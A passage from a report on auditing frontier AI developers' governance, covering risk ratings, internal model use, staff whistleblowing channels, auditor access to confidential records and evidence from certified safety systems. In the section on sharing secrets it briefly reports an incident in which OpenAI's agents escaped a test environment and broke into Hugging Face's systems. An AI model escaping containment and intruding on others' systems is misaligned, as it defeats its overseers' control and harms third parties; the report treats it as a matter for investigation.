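A company can also list a catastrophic risk but rate it so low that nobody pays attention to it. Signatories of the EU Code have to estimate each risk's probability and severity, but they can use words such as "moderate". For an event with no precedent, they will often have to rely on expert judgment, and Ziosi and colleagues note that its limits for frontier AI are still poorly understood. A single score can also hide how uncertain the experts were. In the power grid entry, the highest estimate was 20 times the lowest, but a director who saw only "2%" wouldn't know that.

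Many companies display their ratings on a heat map, a colored grid of likelihood against severity. Suppose a developer scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. One risk has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, so it scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, a total of 5. Another kills about ten people every year and scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for severity, a total of 15. The second risk looks three times as important, although the first causes an average of 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second only 10.

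A severity scale can also hide how bad a catastrophe would be if its top score has no upper limit. If 5 means "more than $100 million in damage", a large fraud and a global pandemic get the same score. The auditor should look for extreme outcomes in the green and yellow parts of the map, and check whether the board sees them despite their low scores. A company could avoid the problem by reporting every risk of mass casualties separately, with the full range of estimates.

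### Risks from models used inside the company

Registers organized around products are likely to miss dangers from models that the company uses only internally. All three controls in the invented grid entry apply to customers, so an employee with an unfiltered research model, or an AI agent running on the company's own servers, might not encounter any of them.

Developers often use their most advanced models internally before anyone else gets them. Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies approve this internal use than about how they approve public releases. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI answered that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. A register that calls for a review "before release" would have allowed staff to use the model widely before the review.

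Some models may never be released, so a review triggered by release would miss them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry about models the public can't use. An auditor should get a list of every model running on the company's computers, including research versions, check it against records of computing use, and ask which register entries cover each model.

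## Can an auditor tell whether staff safety concerns reach decision makers?

A danger can be missing from the risk register even though an engineer noticed it months ago, because the engineer told nobody or told a manager who did nothing. An auditor can usually trace a written concern and find out who dealt with it. Concerns that people kept to themselves are much harder to find, and there will be more of them at a company where staff are afraid to speak.

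### Five routes for a concern

Most concerns go first to a line manager, who can often fix the problem the same day but may also be responsible for meeting the launch date. The safety team can judge a technical danger better, but the company may dissolve it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, and The Next Web reports that two more safety-related teams no longer existed by February 2026. An auditor should ask who took over the concerns these teams had not resolved.

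An employee who trusts neither can use an anonymous channel, usually a hotline or web form. Anonymity protects the employee, but investigators can ask follow-up questions only if the system lets them reply. Staff can also bypass the executives by going to a director or a regulator.

### What developers promise their staff

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies for raising safety concerns. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but outsiders can't read their full whistleblower policies. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored developers' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

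| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators can write back to an anonymous reporter | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Acknowledgment within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
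| Checks for retaliation for a year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular measurement of whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so some of these companies may deserve higher scores. An auditor with access to internal documents could confirm or correct most of the zeros in a day. The last two items are the most worrying, because a company that doesn't measure its reporting system or watch for retaliation has little basis for telling its directors that staff feel free to speak up.

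### Legal duties in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Illinois passed a similar law, and its whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws require large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

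An auditor can test each of these duties. A company can send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter only if its investigators can write back, and three of the four companies in the table scored zero on that. For the quarterly duty, the auditor would compare the case files with what the directors received. A slide reading "three concerns, all resolved" probably isn't enough, because the laws refer to the reports and responses themselves.

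The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* gives the right to use the channel only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who came across a dangerous flaw might not qualify. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects other employees who tell a supervisor, a director or a government agency about a substantial and specific danger. Neither law clearly protects an employee who confides in an outside auditor, so the auditor should get a written promise of protection from the company before interviewing anyone.

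Illinois's mandatory audits, which start in 2028, may also not cover the channel for staff concerns. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks and transparency and puts the whistleblower duties in another section. The enacted law's list of fines doesn't mention those duties.

### Tracing concerns from receipt to outcome

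Suppose a developer logged 48 safety concerns last year. The auditor picks 20 and traces each one from the first message to the outcome, recording who received it, who decided what to do, what changed and whether the reporter got an answer. A concern that a middle manager closed alone never reached a decision maker, even if the log lists it as resolved.

The log can't show concerns that nobody entered. To find some of those, the auditor starts with last year's incidents and objections in test reports, then searches the chat channels for earlier warnings. If an engineer warned colleagues about a faulty filter in March and the filter failed in May, the log should contain a case from March.

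The auditor then measures how long the company took to respond. Staff closed 40 of the 48 concerns, half of them within 12 days, but the other eight have been open for an average of five months. A company that reported only the closed cases would appear to respond much faster than it does. The auditor should also compare the date of each answer with the date of the decision it concerned, because an answer that takes 12 days comes too late to affect the release if the company released the model after nine.

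Staff closed 30 of the 40 concerns without acting on them. That may be reasonable, since some concerns are duplicates or misunderstandings. The auditor can give a specialist the files on 15 of the closed concerns, with the outcomes removed, and ask what they would have done. If the specialist would have acted on eight of them, the company is dismissing too many concerns. The auditor should also ask whether anybody was willing to delay a release if the company acted on a quarter of all concerns but on none raised in the two weeks before a launch.

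The auditor can also test the channel by submitting invented reports and tracking them. The auditor agrees on the wording with one director and doesn't tell the people who run the channel. The reports should describe a plausible danger without accusing a real person, and the director should be ready to step in before staff waste much time on them. The auditor checks whether an acknowledgment arrives, whether anyone tries to identify the sender, and whether the concern appears in the next board papers. A few test reports can expose a broken channel but can't prove that it is reliable. Six test reports would all get through 26 percent of the time even if the channel lost one report in five.

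### What it means when there are few reports

A low number of reports can mean that staff have few concerns, that they are afraid to report, or that they think nobody will act. Some executives make this harder to judge by aiming for no reports at all. NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems, points out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees about the system or by making them uncomfortable using it.

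An anonymous survey can help to distinguish between the explanations. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 employees reply, and 100 of them had a serious safety concern in the past year, which 40 raised and 60 didn't. If 45 of those 60 expected to be ignored or to damage their careers if they spoke up, the 48 concerns in the log are a poor guide to what staff know. The 300 who didn't reply may include the most frightened employees, so the auditor should compare response rates between teams.

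The Future of Life Institute's standard of good practice is that at least 70 percent of staff agree, in a survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company-wide average can hide the views of the staff who matter most. In a company of 1,000 employees, a safety team of 30 would lower the result by only three percentage points if all of its members disagreed. The auditor should report results by team, except where a team is so small that managers could guess who gave which answer.

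The largest study of reporting systems suggests that a high number of reports is often a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used NAVEX data on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They compared how actively each company used its system with its record of lawsuits and government fines. In the 2018 version of the study, a one standard deviation increase in use (roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth) was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years.

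In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch interpret a high number of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early. That is plausible, but the study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because companies weren't randomly assigned to use their internal reporting systems more. Stubben and Welch also found, in a passage that Internal Auditor quotes, that companies with weaker governance and internal controls used their systems less, and those companies might well have had more lawsuits anyway.

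The study also doesn't measure the benefit of introducing a reporting system, because all the companies it compares had one. Its reports cover matters such as harassment and theft, which differ from AI safety concerns. However, its finding that fast-growing companies were less likely to use their systems actively seems relevant to AI developers.

A reporting channel can do harm if reports lead to no action. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems in which punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant. According to the paper, a reporting system can also make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

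### Checking for retaliation

To look for retaliation, an auditor compares the later pay, bonuses, roles and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues. Suppose 12 employees reported under their own names and four left within a year, when about 10 percent of comparable staff would normally leave. At that rate, the chance of four or more leaving is less than 3 percent. But people who report a serious concern may already be unhappy with the company, so the figure justifies reviewing the four files but doesn't prove retaliation. The auditor would check whether the manager who made each decision knew about the report, and whether any complaints about the employee's work began before it. This test can't cover anonymous reporters unless they identify themselves.

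In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused her of sexually discriminating against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false". An auditor with access to the company's files could find out when the coworker first complained, who knew of the executive's objections, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against other people.

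The second dispute concerns the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the fall. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. An auditor could read the investigation file in confidence and compare the dismissals with how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke the same rules.

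Former employees are often freer to talk, so the auditor should contact everyone who left the relevant teams in the past two years. Some will have a grievance and others will still own shares, so their accounts are most useful when they lead to a record, such as the email in which they first raised a concern. Before these interviews, the auditor should read the severance and confidentiality agreements that people signed, not just the templates, which may leave out side letters. If an agreement prevents someone from talking, the company has to release that person in writing.

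### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

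An auditor could have found the problem in an afternoon by reading one signed agreement. Finding out whether Altman knew about the clause would have taken longer. His signature doesn't prove that he read it, but the drafts and the lawyers' emails might have shown whether he had. No audit could have established how many people kept quiet about a danger because of the agreement. Interviews would have been misleading, because former staff who had signed couldn't explain why they had nothing to say.

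The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of AI's dangers involve no illegal act. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

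The hotline was only about three months old. An auditor could have checked whether it accepted concerns about lawful but dangerous conduct, how many it had received, and whether any had reached the directors. The auditor could also have asked the signatories which routes they had tried first.

Some complaints from that summer were specific enough to test. An anonymous employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" (techyes, *Openai safety concerns agi*). OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An auditor could check the employee's account by comparing the date on the invitations with the date of the final test results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on AI's risks. OpenAI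 didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. To test that complaint, an auditor would list every paper staff had submitted for approval and compare the delays and refusals for papers on risk with those for other papers.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers sounded calm in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. The Next Web's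 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

If Coxon's account is right, his concern had reached Anthropic's leaders long before he resigned, and they shared it. An auditor who checked only whether the concern had reached them would find nothing wrong. The auditor would also have to examine what the leaders did next, including whether executives or directors had ever formally considered slowing down, what evidence they saw and what reasons they recorded. That could show whether they had made a deliberate decision or avoided one, but not whether continuing was right.

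Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Under OpenAI's old terms, by contrast, people could lose equity they had already earned. Losing unvested shares is normal when someone resigns and isn't evidence of retaliation. But it gives worried employees a reason to wait before speaking publicly, so an auditor who interviews only people who left recently may hear about problems a year late.

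David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, criticized the company's culture in an October 3 essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the three dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

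Robinson's job left plenty of records that an auditor could use as indirect evidence of the culture. For each of the 12 launches, the auditor could find out how many days his team had to write the safety report, which objections its members made in the drafts, and whether anyone moved the launch date in response. If, for example, the team had asked for more time before seven launches and got it only once, OpenAI's directors would have strong evidence for his account. If he never asked, the auditor would need to find out whether he thought asking was pointless.

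## How much confidential material an auditor needs and can get

Nearly all the records an auditor could use to check Robinson's account are confidential. OpenAI published safety reports for the 12 launches, but only the company can supply the drafts and the messages about launch dates. An auditor has to ask for them, and a company can have legitimate reasons to refuse.

### What public documents show

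Outsiders can learn a good deal about what developers have promised. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from Campos and colleagues. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, which count equally toward the total. On each criterion, a framework scored 0 percent for not mentioning the practice, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary approach. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency.

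Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the median and this combined score was largest in governance, where they were 20 and 75 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so developers could adopt them without new research.

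Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit: Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent. Companies did somewhat better on outside audits. G42 scored 90 percent for promising one every year, although SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

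A zero on internal audit means only that the framework doesn't mention it. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are large listed companies with internal auditors, who may or may not examine AI risks. A company may also do less than its framework promises, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company could score well for promising an outside audit even if it then hired an incompetent auditor. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

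The Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence for its summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public material up to June 3 and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed.

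Meta received a lower grade because it had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticizing the company. The experts disagreed about how to judge companies with no public record. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The governance grade also uses only four indicators, one on legal structure and three on whistleblowing, so it provides little information about who approved a release or what the directors knew.

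### What only inside access reveals

To find out how a company made a particular decision, an auditor needs records that the company doesn't publish.

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Board minutes and papers | Whether directors saw the test results before a release, and what they asked |
| Dissenting advice | Who opposed the release, and whether anyone answered the objection |
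| Draft risk assessments | Whether a rating fell between drafts, and who asked for the change |
| Incident files | How long staff knew about a failure before they fixed or disclosed it |
| Chat records | What people knew and wanted before they wrote the formal record |
| Security findings | Which known weaknesses remained when the company called its security adequate |

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting confidential material with secure channels and legal safeguards. Gomez and colleagues think the case for giving internal auditors unrestricted access is clearest for information about a company's structure. Much of this information is nearly public already, and a leak would do only modest damage to the company's reputation, but a governance audit without it is superficial. Model weights are far more dangerous to share, and a governance auditor seldom needs them.

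More access doesn't always improve an audit by much. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to audit other models. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's inner workings it could see. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than access to the inner workings. But that access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input.

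These experiments didn't involve company records, although Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documents and logs. The results may partly apply to such records. An auditor could probably check an honest company's routine approvals from summaries and a few samples, but would need the original files to find out whether someone had altered the evidence.

### Why a company might refuse

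Legal privilege is probably the hardest objection to overcome. In the United States, a company can usually keep its confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice. If it voluntarily shows one of these documents to an outsider, it generally waives the privilege, and a family suing over a death could then demand the same document. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let companies show a privileged document to one outsider and keep the privilege against everyone else. A company may therefore withhold a lawyer's memo from an auditor only to keep it out of court.

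But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn v. United States* in 1981. An engineer who told the company's lawyer when the filter failed can tell the auditor too. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary test report doesn't make it privileged either. Documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit have a separate protection that is harder to lose. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by showing such documents to its auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was not its opponent. Congress could also protect privileged material that developers show to AI auditors. It already lets banks give privileged documents to federal examiners without waiving privilege against anyone else.

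Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a company can share them under a confidentiality agreement without losing its legal rights. In practice, though, an auditor could still take what they learn to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) describes two precautions under discussion for evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. One would bar them from working inside two companies at once, which is reasonable for individuals but would be difficult for whole organizations while so few organizations do this work. The other would have company employees watch the evaluators work. In a governance audit, the observer could see whose messages the auditor was reading, and other staff would soon hear about it.

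A governance auditor often doesn't need to see a company's secrets. If a sign-off record describes a new training method, the company can black out the description and leave the names, the date and the objections. Redaction won't work if the secret is the evidence the auditor needs, as it was for much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that their most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

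National security law can prohibit disclosure. The US government classifies some information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, so a developer may not be allowed to show an auditor without a security clearance how its model answered questions about them. An auditor with a clearance could read the results, or a government agency could confirm that they support the company's conclusion. Clearances can take months, and foreign citizens usually can't get them. An auditor without a clearance can still normally check that the tests took place and that the right people received the results. Someone with a clearance should also check that the company isn't using secrecy to hide an ordinary mistake.

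Companies also fear that outside access will make their models easier to steal or misuse. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied this risk for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with funding from Google. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all. One of their examples is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved researchers in 2023.

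The RUSI report concerns access to models, and it covers company records only where they describe how a developer built or tested one. Hurel and colleagues give indicative ratings of how dangerous each kind of access is, with permission to change a model's internals rated the most dangerous. Test data and results are among the least dangerous overall, though the risk of accidental exposure is high and the results could show an attacker where a model's defenses are weak. The ratings don't cover board minutes. Leaked minutes could be very embarrassing, but nobody could use them to run the model. Reports on security weaknesses need more care, and an auditor can often wait until engineers have fixed a weakness before reading the technical details.

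Privacy is a reasonable concern too, because chat records contain medical news and complaints about colleagues as well as safety decisions. Incident files may include users' conversations. Under European law, a company must have a lawful basis for sharing personal data and share no more than the purpose requires. The auditor can limit the search to named work channels and particular dates, and let someone outside the team remove private passages. Code names can protect users and junior staff, but the names of the people who approved a release should stay because the auditor needs to know who made the decision.

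Finally, people may speak less frankly if they expect an outsider to read the record. Some evidence for this comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of its meetings would become public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found that inexperienced members conformed more, but that they came to meetings better prepared.

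The Fed's members knew that the public would eventually read their words. An auditor who reads minutes in confidence should have a smaller effect, but directors might still move an awkward discussion to a phone call. Auditors can discourage this by recording a nonconformity when a required record of a decision is missing. Auditors can also compare minutes from before and after the first audit. If a committee's minutes shrink from six pages to one, the auditor should ask its members why.

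### Ways to share secrets safely

Courts face a similar problem when software companies sue each other over patents. They often let one side's experts read the other's source code in a supervised room, on a computer with no internet connection, and print only a limited number of pages. A developer could set up a reading room for auditors on similar terms.

Auditors can work on company premises without accepting the company's limits on their investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the two sides had agreed on in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Working in OpenAI's offices protected the company's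 secrets and did little to hinder the investigation. But investigators with a fixed list of questions can't easily follow an unexpected lead, and a company that can redact anything non-public could remove almost every new finding.

Limits on notes and copying need similar care, because an auditor who can't take notes will have trouble defending a finding that the company disputes six months later. One solution is to keep notes on confidential documents at the company's offices, encrypted with a key that only the auditor holds, though interview notes should still be kept outside the company.

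Hurel and colleagues recommend several controls that would also work for records:

- security screening for outside staff
- systems from which nobody can export files
- access that expires automatically
- a duty to report any breach

Two of their other recommendations need changes for a governance audit. They want someone to log and review each session, but the managers under audit shouldn't see a log of which files the auditor opened. They also want contracts to require outsiders to destroy data. But auditors of listed American companies have to keep their working papers for seven years, and AI auditors will need to keep evidence too, perhaps as a sealed copy with a third party.

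The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and only after they have shown that they can protect it. The forum represents developers, and its advice mainly covers model testing and explicitly excludes broader auditing. It is fair to ask auditors to prove that they can keep secrets, but the "minimum necessary" rule is harder to apply because an auditor often can't tell whether a message matters before reading it. If the company alone decides what is necessary, it could leave out the most damaging messages and claim to have followed the rule.

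A neutral party whom both sides trust, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, can settle some of these disputes. The company would first list every document it had withheld or redacted, with the date, author, recipients and reason, as companies do in American lawsuits when they claim privilege. The neutral party would then read a sample of the withheld material and decide whether the reasons were valid. The company should agree in advance to accept the decision. For privileged documents, the neutral party could start with the list alone, because showing even a neutral reader the contents might waive the privilege.

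The auditor should then write a confidential report for the board and a shorter public one. Readers of the public report need to know whether the missing material would change their view, as confidential material changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. The public report should therefore state whether its conclusions match those of the confidential one. If the confidential report describes three serious weaknesses and the public one can describe only two, the public one should at least disclose that there is a third.

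### How to report a refusal

Some requests will still fail. Financial auditors have rules for this. If managers withhold evidence, the auditor asks them to reconsider, tells the board and looks for other evidence of the same facts. If the missing evidence could matter but affects only part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for that part. If the possible effects are serious and widespread, the auditor gives no opinion.

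A governance auditor can follow the same approach. Suppose an auditor asks for the safety group's written advice on four releases, and the company provides three documents but withholds the fourth as privileged. The auditor asks for a copy with the legal advice removed, and the company refuses. Interviews confirm that the group met before the fourth release, but nobody will describe what it recommended. The report should state what the company withheld, the reason it gave and what else the auditor tried. The auditor can conclude that the company followed its rules on advice for three releases, but has to leave the fourth undetermined. If the company withholds all four documents, the auditor should give no conclusion on whether it follows those rules.

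Missing records also weaken conclusions from a sample. In the earlier sample of 59 filter exemptions, finding no late approvals put the upper limit on the rate of late approvals at 5 percent. If the company had withheld three of the 59 records, the auditor would have to allow for all three approvals being late, which would raise the upper limit to about 12.6 percent. Replacing them with three other records wouldn't solve the problem, since the company may have withheld the original three because their approvals were late.

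A company's refusal to share records doesn't prove that it broke a rule, and the audit report shouldn't imply that it does. The refusal is more suspicious if the company has also rejected a reading room, a redacted copy and a neutral reader. A legal right to see the records, such as the access clause in Illinois's audit law, can strengthen the auditor's position. Without one, the auditor depends on the contract, which should allow the auditor to publish what kind of record the company withheld, the reason it gave and how the missing record affects the audit's conclusion. If a company won't agree to that before the audit starts, the auditor should probably turn down the work.

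## Do audited and certified organizations have fewer accidents?

Certified workplaces tend to have fewer injuries than similar uncertified ones, often by about 10 to 20 percent. But part of that gap can exist before the first audit, and almost none of the research concerns disasters. There are no comparable studies of AI developers, so the case that governance audits would make them safer rests partly on evidence from factories, hospitals and construction sites.

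Suppose certified factories report eight injuries a year per 1,000 workers and uncertified ones report ten. Certification may have prevented the two additional injuries. Or careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call selection. Or certified factories may have just as many injuries but report fewer of them.

If the difference in injuries is real, a customer can use certification to choose a supplier without knowing what caused the difference, but a legislature deciding whether to require certification needs to know. If certification only attracts companies that are already careful, requiring it of every company would prevent no injuries. Customers could also no longer use it to identify careful companies, because careless ones would be certified too. The cause matters in the same way for Illinois, which will require audits of large AI developers from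 2028.

Most researchers deal with selection by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fall from ten to seven at certified factories and from ten to nine at similar uncertified ones, the method attributes a drop of two injuries to certification. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the groups. It fails if the certified companies would have improved faster anyway, for example because a new chief executive who cared about safety both made improvements and sought a certificate. Random assignment would solve this, but companies normally decide whether to seek a certificate.

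### Certified safety management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably most comparable to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. Both require processes and procedures, and OHSAS 18001 sets no maximum injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces. It found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. It also estimated that certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases leading to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

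Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety systems had a lower risk of severe accidents than similar workplaces, but the gap existed before certification and barely changed afterward. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 adopters with 12,297 matched non-adopters. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was 14 percent lower two years before certification (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 24) and 15 percent lower three years after it (3 to 25). Total reportable accidents didn't fall either.

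Dyreborg and colleagues point out that companies may have become safer while preparing for the audit, which would mean that certification caused part of the earlier gap. This could also partly explain why the American results differ, if the American comparison started before companies began preparing. But two years is a long time to prepare, and selection seems at least as likely an explanation.

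Canadian researchers have studied two other programs. In Alberta, companies earn a Certificate of Recognition by passing an audit of their safety management system. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified ones between 2000 and 2015. In Ontario, the workers' compensation board pays firms a rebate on their premiums for completing safety projects and does not require full certification. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) followed 1,680 participants and the same number of matched firms for up to four years.

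| Program and outcome | Change relative to similar firms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta: injuries that kept someone off work | −14% | −17% to −12% |
| Alberta: all disabling injuries | −3% | −6% to 0% |
| Ontario, first firms to join: injuries that kept someone off work, without COVID-19 | −9% | −16% to 0% |
| Ontario, later firms: same outcome | −11% | −18% to −2% |
| Ontario manufacturers: same outcome | −19% | −32% to −4% |
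| Ontario construction firms: same outcome | −9% | −24% to +9% |
| Ontario health care: same outcome | +11% | −5% to +29% |

The two Alberta figures are hard to reconcile with a 14 percent improvement in safety. Disabling injuries include those after which the worker returned immediately on lighter duties. If injuries that kept people off work fell by 14 percent and all disabling injuries by only 3 percent, certified firms probably reduced lost-time injuries more by bringing injured people back sooner than by preventing injuries. Sivaraj and colleagues suggest this explanation for Alberta and think something similar could have happened in Ontario. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that certified firms in Alberta and British Columbia showed no extra improvement in injuries that involved no lost time.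 Certified firms can pay lower insurance premiums, so they have a financial reason to reduce claims as well as injuries.

Ontario's program began a few months before the pandemic, a danger its designers hadn't planned for. Once Sivaraj and colleagues included COVID-19 claims, they found no statistically significant overall benefit for either group of firms. The board added pandemic topics in 2020, but firms still struggled. Infections among health workers account for some of this, so it isn't a clean test of how management systems cope with new hazards. It is still a reason for caution about using results for familiar injuries to predict results for unfamiliar ones.

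A general management standard does even less for safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied the ISO 9001 quality management standard in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

All these studies treat certification as something a firm either has or lacks, but auditors also give scores, and a higher score might mean a safer firm. In British Columbia's construction industry, McLeod's team found clearly different injury rates between firms that scored 96 to 100 percent and those that just reached the 80 percent needed to pass. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, especially the parts on investigating incidents and on assessing and controlling hazards.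 But in *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data*, Robson, Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) couldn't predict later injury claims from the audit scores of 1,240 firms. The questions within each part of that audit gave consistent answers, so the scores apparently measured something other than the risk of injury.

### Hospital accreditation

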